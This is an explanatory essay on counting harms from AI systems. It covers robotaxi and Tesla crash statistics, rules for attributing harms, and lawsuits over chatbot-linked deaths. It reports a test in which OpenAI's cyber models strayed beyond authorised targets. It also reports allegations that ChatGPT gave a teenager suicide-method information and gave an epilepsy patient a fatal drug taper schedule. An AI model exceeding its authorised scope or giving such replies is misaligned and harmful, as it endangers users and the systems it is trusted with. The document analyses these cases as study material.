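In the United States, outside researchers can calculate crashes per mile for only one self-driving car company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires operators of self-driving cars to report crashes, but not the miles they drive. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, counts 159 crashes in the federal reports from 2021 to 2024 that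 were serious enough that a person would probably have told the police. Waymo's vehicles were in 89 of them, and the other 70 involved companies whose mileage outsiders could not check.

When mileage data are missing, a method called quasi-induced exposure can partly make up for them. It roughly measures how much a car was on the road by counting the crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, applied the method to every operator in the federal files. Among human drivers, the ratio of hitting to being hit is 1, because every rear-end crash has one vehicle of each kind. For driverless cars it was 0.12, so they rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended. Without the dominant operator the ratio was 0.14, but with so few crashes it could have been anything from 0 to 0.45.

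The method assumes that a car's own driving doesn't affect how often others hit it. A car that brakes abruptly would get hit more often, which would make it look less prone to hitting others. Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact. The method covers only one type of crash and can't be used to estimate the number of crashes per mile.

### Making Waymo's miles comparable

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. IIHS compared this with the rate for human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same places and years, and found that Waymo's rate was 68% lower. That puts the human rate at about 4 per million miles. Because Waymo had only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between 59% and 75%, even if chance is the only source of error.

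This result depended on how IIHS sorted the crash reports. Self-driving companies had to report even minor scrapes until the rules changed in 2025, while drivers generally have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000. IIHS removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads, and judged only 22% of the remaining 736 to be police-reportable. If that share also applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, someone who did not limit the count to police-reportable crashes would get nearly 6 crashes per million miles and conclude that Waymo was about one and a half times as dangerous as human drivers.

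The remaining error probably makes Waymo look worse relative to human drivers. IIHS says that about half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Its researchers counted each Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but the human figures leave out such crashes when drivers did not report them.

Waymo's own researchers correct for unreported human crashes by raising the human rate. If a third of injury crashes go unreported, the true number is one and a half times the recorded one. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues corrected for unreported crashes, vehicle type and road type, and found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles than the human benchmark. If they had assumed that a third go unreported, removing that correction would still leave 70% fewer.

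A later paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It calculates human crash rates from state mileage data and police-reported crashes, and compares eleven types of crash separately. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human rate, the largest difference of the eleven types, and its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was 92% lower.

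Di Lillo and colleagues used insurance claims instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises their results over 25.3 million miles. Waymo has updated its figures since the journal paper, and EVwire reports the company's totals through March 2026, which cover more than 220 million miles.

| Driverless miles | What the researchers counted | Waymo's reduction |
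|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | 92% |
| About 50 million (IIHS) | Police-reportable crashes | 68% |
| About 50 million (IIHS) | Injury crashes | 81% |
| 56.7 million | Crashes with suspected serious injury or worse | 85% |
| Over 220 million | Crashes with serious injury or worse | 94% |

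The choice of outcome explains some of the spread, since IIHS itself found 68% for one outcome and 81% for the other. Waymo still did better in every comparison, including the one by outsiders, and the comparisons rely on different records of harm. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in the places where the cars drove.

The 94% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo says human drivers would have had 45 more serious crashes over those miles than its cars did, which means roughly 48 for people and 3 for Waymo. With only 3 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The company also says it prevents 13 injury crashes a week. That number would double if the fleet drove twice as many miles equally safely, so an increase doesn't show whether the cars are getting safer.

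Waymo welcomed the IIHS study as confirmation of its own peer-reviewed work, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). IIHS president David Harkey was more guarded, calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and saying that the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Empty cars and different cities

A mile of driving puts fewer people at risk when the car is empty. Human-driven cars always have at least one person inside who could get hurt, but Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in one set of 167 crashes were empty. Someone was injured in 28% of those crashes, compared with 66% of the human drivers' crashes. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44% and removes about 42% of the gap.

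A passenger who wants to know the risk of a ride therefore needs injuries per occupied mile or per trip. Vehicle miles are fine for a city that wants to know how many people traffic injures on its streets, although empty cars add to that traffic. As Jang acknowledges, the adjustment has a drawback because trips with passengers may differ in route, time and speed from trips without them.

Location matters even more. For serious-injury crashes, Waymo gives a human rate of 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A company that drove only in Phoenix, as safely as the people there, would appear to prevent 74% of serious-injury crashes if it compared itself with San Francisco's drivers. Moving a fleet's miles from Phoenix to San Francisco would also raise its overall rate, even if the driving stayed the same, because the overall rate is the weighted average described in the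 previous section.

IIHS also found large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little. Streetsblog USA suggests that San Francisco's smaller gap may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes to report to police. The 68% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of what to expect in a new city.

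### Which human drivers?

*Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) points out that national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving. A car that only matches the average driver is therefore more dangerous than a sober, attentive one. The average is still the right comparison for a city asking what would happen if robotaxis replaced a cross-section of its traffic, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi needs a comparison with taxi drivers.

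The age of the cars in the comparison group also matters. In the insurance study, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than drivers in general and 86% fewer than people driving the newest vehicles, which have features such as automatic emergency braking. For bodily injury, the figures were 92% and 90%. These figures imply that people in the newest vehicles had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. The choice of comparison group hardly affects Waymo's result, but it could eliminate the advantage of a company claiming to be 15% safer than human drivers.

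The comparison group should also match the type of road the AI system drives on. Waymo's earlier human benchmarks covered only surface streets. When Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, extended the benchmarks to freeways, they kept the two road types separate because crash rates per mile differ between them.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but a human driver must keep watching the road. From 2018 to 2022, Tesla reported each quarter how many miles its cars drove between crashes, with and without Autopilot. By these figures, cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often than Teslas with only active safety features switched on.

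But drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose Autopilot has no effect, and cars average one crash per million miles on freeways and two on other roads. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on freeways, the rate with Autopilot will be 1.1 crashes per million miles. If only 30% of miles without Autopilot are on freeways, the rate without it will be 1.7, and Autopilot will appear to prevent 35% of crashes.

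Noah Goodall of the Virginia Transportation Research Council adjusted Tesla's figures for the mix of roads, which he took from a study that had recorded everyday driving in the same models. The advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. Using surveys of who owned the cars, he also estimated that adjusting for drivers' ages would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%. He couldn't make a proper comparison with the general public because Tesla did not make clear in its reports how severe a collision had to be to count as a crash.

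People driving these cars manually also face more curves, poor lane markings and bad weather, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. A driver may take over because conditions have got worse. The miles driven in those conditions then count as manual, and a crash that follows the handover may also count as manual, depending on the time limit in the company's counting rule.

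Tesla also changed its comparison group. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) reports that in January 2022 the company revised its past reports to correct some double counting and merged the cars with and without active safety features into a single group without Autopilot. Readers could no longer compare Autopilot with manual driving in cars that had the same safety features.

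Tesla answered critics by citing an NHTSA finding that crashes had fallen by 40%. According to another article in the AI Incident Database, the agency said that it had not tested Autopilot's safety and had only compared crash rates for cars with and without the system installed. The consultancy Quality Control Systems later obtained the data and found that the mileage was incomplete for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59% after Tesla installed the steering feature. Tesla objected that this analysis excluded the rest of the 43,781 cars. The objection is fair, since the cars with complete records may not have been typical, but the 40% figure is still unreliable because it relied on cars whose mileage was unknown.

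### When a company chooses its users

Driverless cars go only where their operators send them. Companies also restrict who can use other AI systems, and for powerful systems they may have good safety reasons to do so.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could find unknown security flaws in well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company would first give Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Fortune (2026) describes the first group as "only a handful of partners".

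Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that OpenAI checks Daybreak users' identities and account security, monitors their activity, restricts what they may do and requires legal attestations. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the company's cyber models have gone to users such as NATO's communications agency and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland.

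Suppose that 500 such testers use the advanced functions for a month and none misuses them. This is consistent with a true monthly misuse rate as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, about 6,000 of a million users would misuse the functions each month, so the result would be weak evidence of safety even if the testers were a random sample of the public. But vetting keeps out the people most likely to attack someone, and monitoring deters those who get in. The public rate could therefore be far above 0.6%, and testing more vetted users would not reveal it.

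The opposite substitution doesn't work either, because how members of the public use the ordinary version doesn't show what they would do with the advanced functions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier restricted model, completed 95% of a set of sensitive cyber requests, against 1.5% for the general model with its standard safeguards. Vetted and public users therefore differ both in their intentions and in what the software will do for them, much as Massey's two groups of patients differed in both health and nursing.

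On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research, to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for offensive-style work such as penetration testing. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that all Daybreak Red customers will get the model over the following weeks, and that OpenAI is extending early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. These releases are changing the mix of users, so OpenAI would need to report misuse separately for each access tier and period.

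Tests also cover selected situations. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would stay within its authorised targets by giving it difficult tasks and placing deliberately vulnerable services around them. It went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. The comparison is useful because both models were given the test. But the unit is a run designed to elicit violations, so neither percentage estimates how often a customer's task would go wrong. OpenAI likewise says that the figures from its earlier tests of Astra do not describe normal production use.

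### Questions to ask about a published rate

- What is one unit, over what period, and could the harm have happened in every unit counted?
- Could the company increase the number of units without making anyone safer, for example by producing more outputs per patient?
- Does each harm in the numerator belong to a unit in the denominator?
- Do outsiders have the exposure figures, or only the finished rate?
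- Who is in the comparison group, and would those people really be the alternative for whoever is making the decision?
- Did both groups face the same mix of places, roads, ages and difficulty? If not, are the rates for each subgroup available?
- Did the same rule decide which harms counted on both sides, and did harms on both sides have the same chance of being reported?
- Whom did the company keep out, what could the remaining users do with the system, and when did either change?
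- How many harms is the rate based on?

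## Decide which harms count as caused: rules and their errors

After choosing the right exposure and a fair comparison group, an investigator must still decide which harms to count. Most harm rates rely on one of four rules. The investigator counts every harm that follows the exposure, only those that occur within a set time, only those that an expert attributes to the exposure, or only the excess over the background rate.

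Suppose that 100,000 people start using an AI diet planner on the same day, and that 220 of them go to hospital after fainting in the next year. Of these, 200 would have fainted anyway, and the planner's meagre menus caused the other 20. Nobody can tell from the hospital records which 20 they were. A count can miss some of the caused cases, and it can include some of the background cases by mistake:

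reported harms = (caused harms × share of them counted) + (background harms × share of them counted)

Jurin needed only the part of the formula before the plus sign, as long as inoculation had caused every death he counted. The formula assumes that the source records every case. The table applies each rule to the 220 faintings.

| Rule | Caused cases counted | Background cases counted | Reported harms |
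|---|---|---|---|
| Any fainting in the year | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| Fainting in the first 30 days | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| An expert's judgement | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Excess over the background rate | not identified | not identified | 20 |

The 30-day row assumes that 12 of the caused cases come early and that background cases are spread evenly over the year. The expert recognises 80% of the caused cases and wrongly blames the planner for 10% of the background cases. Even at this accuracy, more than half of the 36 reported harms are mistakes, because there were ten times as many background cases as caused ones.

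The two errors can also cancel out. An expert who recognised half of the caused cases and wrongly included 5% of the rest would report 20 harms, which is the correct total, but the system would not have caused half of them.

### Any harm after the exposure

Jurin used this rule when he counted both disputed English deaths, which gave him an upper limit without relying on anyone's opinion about causes. The rule works well when the harm would rarely happen otherwise. For something as common as fainting, the upper limit is eleven times the true figure, which is too high to be much use.

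Opinions about causes can still affect the count, because people decide what to report. *How experiences become data* examined how malaria and HIV drug trials in South Africa and Tanzania collected reports of adverse events, which are medical problems that arise after treatment. Participants chose which problems to mention based partly on what they thought the cause was and how serious the problem seemed. The South African site recorded relatively many events, possibly because its participants were more aware that the trial was looking for side effects.

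### Harms within a time window

A time window is an easy way to exclude most background cases, and anyone can apply it in the same way. Its length is hard to choose, because a window that is too short misses harms that take time to appear, and one that is too long includes the background cases it was meant to exclude.

Researchers studying the same product often count harms over different periods. *Human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination for the prevention of cervical cancer* lists the methods used in trials of one HPV vaccine. One trial collected reports of general symptoms for up to 7 days after each dose, another for 14 days, and another until a month after the third dose. The trials' totals would differ even if the vaccine affected everyone identically.

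Drivers often take over from a driver-assistance system just before impact, so counting only crashes with the system still on would leave out many that it led to. The US regulator and Tesla therefore also count crashes in which the system was on shortly before impact, but they use different time windows.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a qualifying crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. Tesla uses a five-second window in *Article 39*, the safety evidence it compiled to win European approval for its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD. Tesla says this window allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take control.

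| | NHTSA | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the crash | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Which crashes qualify | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployed in any vehicle, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | An airbag or similar restraint deployed in the Tesla, or a speed change of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds |
| Purpose | Finding crashes to investigate | Calculating a crash rate |

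At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in thirty. A driver who crashes half a mile after taking over may well have caused the crash alone. NHTSA can reasonably collect such cases because it can discard them after looking at the details, but in a published rate they would count against the system.

A window that is too short has the opposite effect. If FSD steers a car into a dangerous situation and the crash comes eight seconds after the driver takes over, Tesla's rule counts the crash under manual driving instead of FSD, which makes FSD's crash rate too low and the manual rate too high.

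NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of the agency's Autopilot investigation, gives some idea of how often this might happen. In 55 crashes, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering unintentionally, and 43 of these crashes came less than five seconds later. NHTSA does not give the timing of the other 12, so a five-second window would miss at most 22% of the 55 crashes.

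Tesla's highway figures for 2025 show how much that could matter. The company counted 142 major collisions in 1,206 million miles with FSD, and 2,430 in 11,409 million miles of manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. FSD's rate was 45% lower. The two rates would be equal if about 104 of the manual collisions were attributed to FSD instead. If there were 12 late crashes for every 43 already counted, the most that the Autopilot cases allow, about 40 collisions would move from manual driving to FSD, and FSD's rate would still be 28% lower.

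Even 40 is probably too many, since FSD was presumably still on in many of the 142 crashes. The short window may therefore exaggerate FSD's advantage on highways, but is unlikely to account for all of it. The unmeasured differences that Tesla lists, including weather, traffic and time of day, could matter more.

The rules also differ on how severe a crash must be to count. A two-tonne car that hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 40 km/h slows by only about 1.5 km/h on impact. NHTSA's order covers that crash, but Tesla's definition excludes it, however badly the pedestrian is hurt, unless the impact sets off an airbag or another restraint.

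### An expert's judgement of each case

An expert can use details that a time window ignores, such as a patient's other illnesses or the video from a car. NHTSA's investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and they had video and data logs for many of them. They excluded 165 because another vehicle was at fault and 81 because the crash was unrelated to Autopilot or the system was not fully engaged. They excluded another 131 as indeterminate.

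That left 579 crashes, or 710 counting the indeterminate ones. Excluding a crash for lack of evidence lowers the total as much as ruling out Autopilot as a cause. Fault also differs from cause. If a car brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, the police may blame the driver behind, even though the braking contributed to the crash.

An expert's verdicts usually cannot be checked, because nobody knows the right answers. Drug trials allow a check, because an investigator who blames the drug for a placebo patient's illness must be wrong.

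Investigators in cancer trials rate each adverse event as unrelated, unlikely to be related, or possibly, probably or definitely related to the treatment. Hillman and colleagues (2010) found that investigators in two such trials had rated 50% of the events in the placebo groups as related to the drug, according to *Adverse event (AE) attribution in symptom intervention and cancer prevention trials* (2016). *Questionable value of attribution when interpreting adverse event data* (2007) reports about the same share for one cancer trial's placebo group, and that investigators attributed the same event inconsistently 25% of the time.

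The doctors didn't know who was taking the drug, and Hillman's team counted events rated "possibly" related as related. "Possibly" is a sensible answer about a patient who may be taking the drug, so these ratings don't mean that the doctors were careless. The error comes when someone adds up these answers and presents the total as harms the drug caused. An expert who wrongly included half of the background faintings would add 100 cases to the diet planner's count, five times as many as the planner caused.

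Some placebo patients may have been right to blame their treatment, because people who expect side effects can develop them (the nocebo effect). *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects reported by patients* reports that almost half of the people on placebo in clinical trials have adverse events that are attributed to the drug. Comparisons with untreated groups suggested that ordinary illness and misattribution were unlikely to explain these events. If expectation caused a symptom, then taking the pill caused it even though the drug didn't, and a comparison with placebo leaves that harm out.

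Expectation is much less likely to explain deaths, but investigators misattribute those too. In Harmony Outcomes, a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug judged five deaths to be related to treatment. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* reports that three of those patients were on placebo. Without a placebo group, the investigators would have attributed the other two deaths to the drug, and there would have been no placebo deaths to show that such judgments can be wrong.

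Trials often give investigators little guidance on attributing harms. *Identification, collection, and reporting of harms among non-industry-sponsored randomized clinical trials* looked at drug trials in critically ill patients. Of the 30 protocols its reviewers obtained, 16 had instructions on attribution, and most of these told the investigator at each site to use their best judgment. In one trial, an independent board reviewed the events.

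Giving assessors the background rate seems to help. *Adverse drug reactions in drug information databases* asked pharmacists and pharmacy students whether drugs had caused the symptoms in short case descriptions. Those who saw how often the symptoms occurred on placebo considered the drug a less likely cause and interpreted the cases more appropriately.

### Excess over the background rate

Subtracting the expected number of harms from the observed number avoids judging individual cases. For the diet planner, 220 minus 200 gives the correct answer, 20. But the result depends heavily on the estimate of 200 background cases, which comes from the comparison group. An estimate of 180 would double the excess to 40, and an estimate of 220 would reduce it to zero. Each of these estimates is off by only 10%, and a poorly chosen comparison group can easily produce a larger error.

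Chance adds to the uncertainty. Even if investigators knew to expect exactly 200 cases, an observed count of 220 would be consistent with a true excess of anywhere from 0 to about 50. The excess is also a net figure. If the planner caused 20 people to faint and its meal reminders prevented 15 others from fainting, the excess would be 5. A regulator deciding whether to allow the planner may want that net figure, but it would undercount the people the planner hurt.

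Courts and insurers often want to know how likely it is that the exposure caused one particular person's harm. The usual answer starts from the relative risk (RR), the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The formula is the excess cases divided by all the cases among exposed people.

| RR | Cases expected without exposure | Cases with exposure | Excess | Probability of causation |
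|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 20 ÷ 120 = 17% |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 200 ÷ 300 = 67% |

The probability of causation exceeds 50% when the relative risk (RR) exceeds 2, and some American courts have used that as a test. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after swine flu vaccination. The court held that an RR above 2 made it more likely than not that the vaccine had caused a given case of the syndrome.

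Under this test, everyone who fell ill after exposure receives compensation if the RR is 3, including the third who would have fallen ill anyway, but nobody does if the RR is 1.2, although the exposure caused one case in six. US Senator Orrin Hatch proposed paying each of these people a share of the full award equal to the fraction of cases caused by the exposure, which is a sixth at an RR of 1.2.

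### When the formula understates the cases

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, objected that the formula counts only "excess" cases, those that would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. An exposure can also contribute to a case by making it happen sooner, but the formula leaves that case out if it would have occurred by the end of the study anyway.

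In their example, 24 soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test develop leukaemia over 20 years, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. RR is 24 ÷ 18, or 1.33, and the formula gives 25%. That is right if the radiation produced harmful mutations in six men and had no effect on the rest. Or the radiation might have brought on all 24 cases five years early. Without it, six of them would have occurred after the 20 years ended, so the excess is still six, but the radiation harmed all 24 men.

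Both explanations fit the same data, so a larger study would not help to choose between them. That choice requires knowing how radiation causes leukaemia. If the exposure never prevents the disease, 25% is the lowest possible share of cases to which it contributed, and the true share could be 100%. According to *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999), one of the most common errors among expert witnesses is to treat the two shares as the same without qualification.

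The formula can also mislead when RR compares death rates per year instead of the shares of people who have died by a given date. Greenland and Robins imagine an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life. If the death rate is constant, the exposed die at twice the usual rate, so the formula gives 50%. After the average remaining lifetime of an unexposed person, 86% of the exposed have died, and 63% would have died by then without the exposure. The excess is 27% of the deaths by that time, even though the exposure hastened all of them.

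Schachtman Law's *Contra Parascandola's Reduction of Specific Causation to Risk* replies that this argument doesn't help plaintiffs who rely on evidence of increased risk, because it undermines their evidence too. That is a fair point about lawsuits, since data that can't distinguish 25% from 100% also can't show that a particular soldier was probably harmed. But the reply doesn't make the formula a reliable estimate of how many people an exposure hurt.

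The choice of measure depends on whether timing matters. For deaths during childbirth, Greenland and Robins recommend the excess, because the relevant outcome is whether the patient survives the delivery. Over a long enough period, though, the excess for any cause of death falls to zero, since everyone dies eventually. The average years of life lost is then more informative, and researchers can estimate it with a good comparison group.

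The shares for different causes can also add up to more than 100%. Some people get lung cancer only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos, and those cases count fully toward each cause. Showing that a user's own choices contributed to a harm therefore does not reduce the share of harms to which an AI system contributed.

### Counting every harm in randomised groups

Random allocation provides the background number to subtract. If researchers randomly assign people to use the diet planner or not, they can count every fainting in both groups, 220 and 200 in the example, and take the difference without having to determine what caused each one.

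It even corrects for a poor expert, as long as he doesn't know who used the planner. Suppose he recognises 80% of the caused cases but wrongly includes half of the background cases. He will report 116 harms among the users and 100 in the other group, a difference of 16. His 100 false attributions in each group cancel out, so the only error left is the four caused cases he missed.

Both groups must have the same chance of reporting a harm. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* warns that a treatment group with more study visits has more opportunities to mention problems. The recommendations favour attributing individual events where possible, but advise recording harms in both groups and comparing the rates because attribution is difficult.

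Randomisation also can't fix a harm recorded under the wrong name. Study 329 was a randomised trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents with depression. SmithKline Beecham, the drug's maker, sponsored the trial, and the 2001 paper reporting it implied that the drug was safe and effective. In 2015 researchers published a reanalysis, for which they had obtained the original case report forms for 34% of the 275 participants.

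*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that some events the researchers judged to be suicidality were recorded in the trial's data as "mood lability", which sounds like little more than changeable moods. Anyone comparing suicidal events between the two groups would have missed these cases, however well the participants had been randomized. The researchers reclassified them as suicidality and concluded that the trial had shown neither safety nor efficacy. They had original forms for only a third of participants, so similar errors may remain in the data for the rest.

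Many harms are too rare to detect in a trial of practical size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 200 to 220 faintings per 100,000 people, researchers would need about 820,000 people in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could give a feature to a random half of them, but it would also need their hospital records. Other trials would be unethical, such as one that assigned suicidal people to a chatbot suspected of making them worse. Once nearly everyone uses a product, it is hard to keep a control group away from it or a competitor's version.

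A trial is unnecessary when the harm has only one possible cause. Greenland and Robins point out that in many food poisoning outbreaks, nobody would have had the disease without the contaminated food. The background rate is then zero, so every case counts as caused by the food.

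## Apply the rules to chatbot deaths, medical devices and AI agents

Unlike food poisoning, most harms that people blame on AI have a background rate above zero. People died by suicide before chatbots existed, and surgeons injured patients before their navigation software used machine learning. The parties to disputes over these harms often apply different attribution rules without stating them, so they get different counts from the same events.

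### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a California high school student, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to the *First Amended Complaint* of his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In their original complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". As Fortune (2025) summarises their allegations, he told ChatGPT in December 2024 that he was having suicidal thoughts. Its replies sometimes included crisis resources but often didn't, and some gave him information about methods. He mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content.

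OpenAI responded in court that November that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers said the chatbot had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help from "crisis resources and trusted individuals" (Carrier Management, 2025). They also said he had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also argued that, if the death had any cause, Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to it.

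The parents and OpenAI both apply the expert's-judgement rule. They read the same chat history and decide what caused one death.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts suggest that his risk was well above average before he opened an account, but they don't show that ChatGPT had no effect. A teenager who already has suicidal thoughts may be easier to harm with a bad reply, just as John White's infirmity made him more likely to die of inoculated smallpox.

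The parents' 1,275 mentions of suicide may include some of the 100 referrals that OpenAI counts in its favour, because a reply that gives a crisis line's number will often mention suicide. Neither total shows what the other replies contained or how Adam reacted to them.

A claim of misuse concerns fault. If Adam broke the terms of use, OpenAI may owe his parents less, but his death could still have depended on the replies he got.

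To judge the cause, a court would need the whole chat history in order, along with any medical and school records from before September 2024. The most useful passages would be those where his plans changed soon after a reply, or where he was about to confide in someone and then didn't. Even then, nobody can observe what he would have done if the chatbot had refused to continue those conversations.

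Hindustan Times includes the case in its late 2026 overview of suits against OpenAI, and reports no ruling on what caused the death.

### Later suits and what they would add to a count

On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued over her death. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a suit in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. The overview in Hindustan Times also lists a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, and a man's claim that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him.

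The number of deaths in these seven suits depends on the case definition.

| Suit | Suicides of users | All deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | 1 | 1 |
| Habib | 1 | 1 |
| The daughter in the CBS News report | 1 | 1 |
| Wan | 0 | 1 |
| Greenwich | 1 | 2 |
| Florida State University | 0 | 2 |
| Alleged poisoning plan | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 8 |

A death rate per user should exclude the Greenwich man's mother and the two people shot in Florida, unless they were also users. Including them would repeat Jurin's mistake of counting Francis Bacon in the numerator but not the denominator. Measuring the danger to bystanders requires a separate count.

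The Habib and Wan cases also need different evidence. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to Mathias's parents, a police investigation named long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. His parents also say that he had no history of mental health problems. If so, the explanation that OpenAI gave in the Raine case wouldn't apply. But some teenagers die by suicide without any recorded illness, so the lack of a history doesn't show that the chatbot caused his death.

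A time window could include or exclude this death depending on when it starts. The parents say that on 30 March 2026 Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that he died 23 days later. A 14-day window starting from that conversation would exclude his death. A window starting from his last use would include it, since the parents say that ChatGPT helped him schedule a post on the night he died.

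The claim in the Wan case has two links, from ChatGPT's advice to the drug taper and from the taper to Wan's death. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that Wan worried that her anti-seizure drug was affecting her speech in job interviews. The suit alleges that GPT-4o, an older model that ChatGPT still offered, gave her a schedule for cutting her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days. She died about two days after the last dose. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

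The first link is whether stopping the drug killed her. The recorded cause of death doesn't establish this, because people who take their medication also die this way. The drug level in her body is better evidence. According to the complaint, it was about a fifth of the lower end of the usual therapeutic range.

The second link is whether she would have stopped the drug without ChatGPT. She already had a reason to stop. But The New York Times found that she expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times, and a different reply to any of these might have changed her mind. A court could compare her plans before and after ChatGPT's replies and check whether she also got advice elsewhere.

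OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that GPT-4o is no longer available. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* dates the model's removal from the consumer app to 13 February, the day after she died. The removal is relevant to the harm rate of newer versions, but not to whether GPT-4o contributed to this death. When the article was published, OpenAI had not yet answered in court and no court had ruled on the allegations.

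### How many suicides to expect among users

The excess rule starts with the number of deaths that would have occurred anyway. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, as IBTimes UK reports. Suppose the same 300 million people do so throughout a year. The World Health Organization's latest worldwide estimate, for 2021, is about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year. If chatbots had no effect and these users were at average risk, the expected number of deaths would be

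300,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 27,000 a year

The 27,000 suicides a year come to about 520 a week. Everyone in this example uses ChatGPT every week, so almost all of the people who died would have used it in their last seven days. A rule that attributed every suicide within a week of use to ChatGPT would count nearly all 27,000, even though ChatGPT had caused none of them.

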